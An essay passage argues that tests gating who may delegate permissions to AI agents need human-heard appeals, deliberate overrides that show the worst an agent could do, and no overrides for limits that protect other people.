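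Any test that blocks people will block some of them wrongly, so anyone who fails needs a way to challenge the result. Passi and Singh want organisations to set up meaningful ways to contest decisions after an agent fails, and the same reasoning applies to a decision about its user. Someone who fails could see which mistakes she missed, take a new set of tasks, or submit other evidence, such as work a colleague has checked. A person should hear the appeal, because the software that produced the wrong result is likely to do so again.

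An override lets the user go ahead without proving anyone wrong. The case for allowing one is strong when only her own interests are at stake. It should take more effort than OpenClaw's old "yes", or it will be one more prompt to click through. The tool could show the user her test result and the worst thing the agent could do with the permission, then require her to confirm again the next day. Nobody has tested whether this would make people choose better, but it would at least ensure that those who went ahead had been told what they were risking.

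Users shouldn't be able to override a limit that protects somebody else. An accountant who failed a test of her ability to supervise an agent could still insist on letting it pay her own household bills. To let it post entries in her firm's ledger, she would need to win an appeal or persuade the firm to accept the risk.
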